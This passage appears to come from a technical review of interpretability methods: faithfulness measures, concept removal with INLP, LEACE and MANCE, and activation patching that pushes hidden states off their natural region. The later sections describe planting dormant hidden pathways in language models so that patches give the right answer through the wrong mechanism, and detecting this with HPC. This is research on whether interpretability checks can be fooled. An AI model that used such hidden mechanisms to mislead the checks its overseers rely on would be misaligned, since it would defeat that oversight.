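Li and colleagues combined their two perturbations with four measures of the output: the loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the vocabulary, the logit of the correct token and the logit of the predicted token. They tested the combinations on 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

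They took their tests from psychology, where researchers ask whether a questionnaire is reliable (whether it gives consistent results) and valid (whether it measures what it should). All the faithfulness measures gave the same result when repeated on the same data. To check consistency across J batches of text, Li and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha:

α = J/(J − 1) · (1 − Σ var(Xⱼ) / var(ΣXⱼ))

Here Xⱼ is a concept's score on batch j, and the variances are across concepts. Alpha is close to 1 when the same concepts score high across batches. The usual minimum is 0.9.

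| Perturbation | Loss | Divergence | Correct token | Predicted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny step (GRAD) | Failed | Too slow to test | Passed | Passed |
| Removal (ABL) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Li and colleagues suspect that GRAD failed with the loss because of how the model was trained. Adding the same tiny step to every hidden state is like changing a bias term, and training has already brought the average effect of such changes on the loss close to zero, so what remains may be mostly noise.

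To be valid, the six remaining faithfulness measures should agree more with each other than with measures of readability, or how easily people can understand a concept. They did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) that averaged about 0.5 among the faithfulness measures and was between 0.0 and 0.3 with readability. Results were similar for other layers and for GPT-2 small.

But a τ of 0.5 means that two measures rank about a quarter of concept pairs in opposite order. These tests also can't detect a shared flaw, such as zeros that push hidden states off-distribution in every batch.

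TCAV scored higher on faithfulness than sparse autoencoders, which scored higher than neurons. However, TCAV's score came from a single concept, harmful questions, which Li and colleagues chose and trained a classifier to find. The other two scores were averages over 100 random concepts. *AxBench* (2025) later found that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering a model, though steering usually adds a concept rather than removing it.

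Researchers still use projection to compare ways of finding concepts. The method in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) produced the largest change in confidence in six of nine comparisons. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) also removes a random direction as a control, similar to the random word selections in ICE. Removing the concept's direction should do more harm than removing the random one.

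### When random directions do more damage

Some properties span more than one direction. For example, a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence has 41 possible labels in a standard dataset. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared three ways to remove this property from BERT's hidden states.

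INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects out the directions that classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average state for that label and the average for all others. LEACE also uses the labels to choose its directions, and provably removes all linear information about the property.

The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1 percent before any removal.

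| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

With INLP, removing random directions damages BERT more than removing the directions for grammatical relations, so the test gives no evidence that BERT uses these relations. The other two methods give clear evidence that it does. INLP removes so much that the model loses almost all its ability whether or not the directions are random. *LEACE* (2023) had already warned that an effect is hard to attribute to one concept when INLP removes hundreds of dimensions.

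*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) limits the damage in another way. The idea is that an edit is safer if the result still looks like a natural hidden state. The method finds the natural hidden states nearest to the one being edited, estimates the directions in which those neighbours vary, and edits only along those directions, in small steps. Across 119 settings with text and images, adding this procedure to earlier methods removed more of the target concept with little harm to other concepts.

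### How patching leaves the natural region

Hidden states can become unnatural even when every replacement value comes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for states that fill a disc of radius r. Measure two states from the centre of the disc, and let them be (r, 0) and (0, r). Both are on the edge, so both are natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

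√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 41 percent beyond the edge. If both states are drawn uniformly from the disc, only about one mixture in ten falls outside the disc.

The same problem arises for any region that doesn't contain every combination of its coordinates' values. Patching can build any combination of naturally occurring values by starting with a state that has the first value and copying in the others one at a time from states that have them. If patching never left the region, the region would have to contain every such combination. The only convex regions that do are boxes whose sides line up with the axes.

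Grant and colleagues then measured three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average hidden states of two conditions. A sparse autoencoder encodes a hidden state and reconstructs it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a new set of axes for hidden space so that some of them carry a chosen variable, then swaps the values on those axes between inputs.

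For each method, Grant and colleagues calculated the earth mover's distance, the least average distance needed to move one set of points onto another. In all three cases, the distance between altered and natural states was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. The autoencoder's reconstruction moved the states even before anyone removed a concept. Grant and colleagues stress that these distances don't show that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

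### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether an unnatural hidden state matters depends on how later layers use it. Suppose two features usually rise together, from (2, 1) on some inputs to (8, 5) on others, and later layers use only the sign of the second. Replacing the 5 with a 1 produces (8, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence from natural hidden states harmless for claims about which features affect the output.

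A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example is a small layer that reads four numbers and has three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if the units add up to more than zero. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to each B state.

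| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ patched = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| B₂ patched = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce class A, but patched B₁ does so only through u₃, which is never active for a natural A state. The experiment therefore appears to succeed without providing evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

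As a check, Grant and colleagues project the patched states onto the line between A₁ and A₂. The change of class disappears, and they conclude that the divergence caused it. This check is weaker than it seems, because the projection also cancels the patch on B₂, which used only u₁, a unit that natural A states use too. Both patched states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, for which the network computes a sum of 0.

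A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, a later layer adds a signal from the context, and a strong enough signal produces a third class, C. Patched B₁ gives class A until the signal exceeds 0.75 and then switches to C. No natural state gives C unless the signal exceeds 1.25.

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues train DAS with an extra penalty that pulls each altered state towards natural states with the same values of the variables. In a synthetic task, training on this penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance along the relevant axes from 0.032 to 0.007, and the swaps still produced the intended answer more than 99 percent of the time. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they had no general way to tell the two apart.

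### Planting hidden pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen built a test for whether patching a hidden state produces the intended answer through the wrong mechanism. They added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The units in these pathways fire only when their input exceeds its highest value on any of the test prompts, so adding them doesn't change the models' answers to those prompts. Liu and Chen then patched hidden states to switch a verb between singular and plural or a pronoun between "he" and "she". If a patch produced the intended answer but failed once they turned the added units off, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

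Their detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), checks the layers after the patch. It records each neuron's range in natural runs that give the same answer, repeats the patched run with every neuron held within its range, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD on natural prompts|

LD is the logit difference between the two answers. In the example above, u₃ is always 0 for natural A states, so clamping removes the whole effect of the patch on B₁. The patch on B₂ keeps its full effect because 0.25 is within the natural range of u₁. Unlike the projection check, HPC distinguishes the two cases.

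The table shows how well four tests picked out wrong-mechanism successes among all successful patches. The values are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and each range covers the averages for all models and both tasks.

| Test | Planted pathway pushes neurons out of range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural hidden state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
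| Adding the unnatural part to other states (Grant and colleagues) | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC after projecting onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

For pronouns, distance from natural states at the site of the patch did worse than chance in every model at identifying patches that worked for the wrong reason. Those patches tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the hidden state can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while altering the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one. Keeping a hidden state close to natural ones therefore does not guarantee that later layers process it normally.

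The high HPC scores in the middle column are partly by design, since these pathways produce the out-of-range activity that HPC detects. The last column is the harder test. In the small example, u₁ = 0.25 and u₂ = 0.5 are each normal for class A but never occur together, and clamping each unit separately would miss this. First projecting onto natural combinations helped in most cases. For pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, neither version of HPC was better than chance.

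### Directions found by optimisation

A search for the direction that best changes the answer can select a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example with three coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries the difference the model uses.

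Suppose the output is h₂ + h₃, and two inputs have hidden states (3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, −1), with outputs 1 and −1. Their activations along v = (1, 1, 0) are 3 and −3. Replacing the first input's activation with the second's changes its hidden state to (0, −3, 1) and its output to −2. The sign flips as intended, but only because the patch turned a difference in h₁, which the output ignores, into a change in h₂, which is 0 for both inputs. The patch did not change h₃, the coordinate responsible for the original difference in outputs.

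Liu and Chen found that DAS often does this when the model has pathways that allow it. They trained DAS on models with planted pathways that push neurons out of range. On pronouns, those pathways produced more than half of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes. On verbs, this was true of at most 7 percent of successes in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. A high success rate for a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

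In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training cut the share on pronouns from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, the penalty helped much less, and at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

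In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successes from standard patches and ordinary DAS lost more than a typical natural margin under HPC. The exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on verbs lost more than that margin when DAS was barred from its usual direction and the main axis of variation. These may be natural examples of pernicious divergence, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

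The low figure for standard methods is evidence against only one kind of pathway, the kind that pushes neurons out of range. In tests with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 percent of those that didn't. HPC also checks only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention. Liu and Chen tested patches designed to produce a specific answer, so it is still unknown how often setting a concept's activation to zero triggers a hidden pathway and so inflates the concept's faithfulness score.
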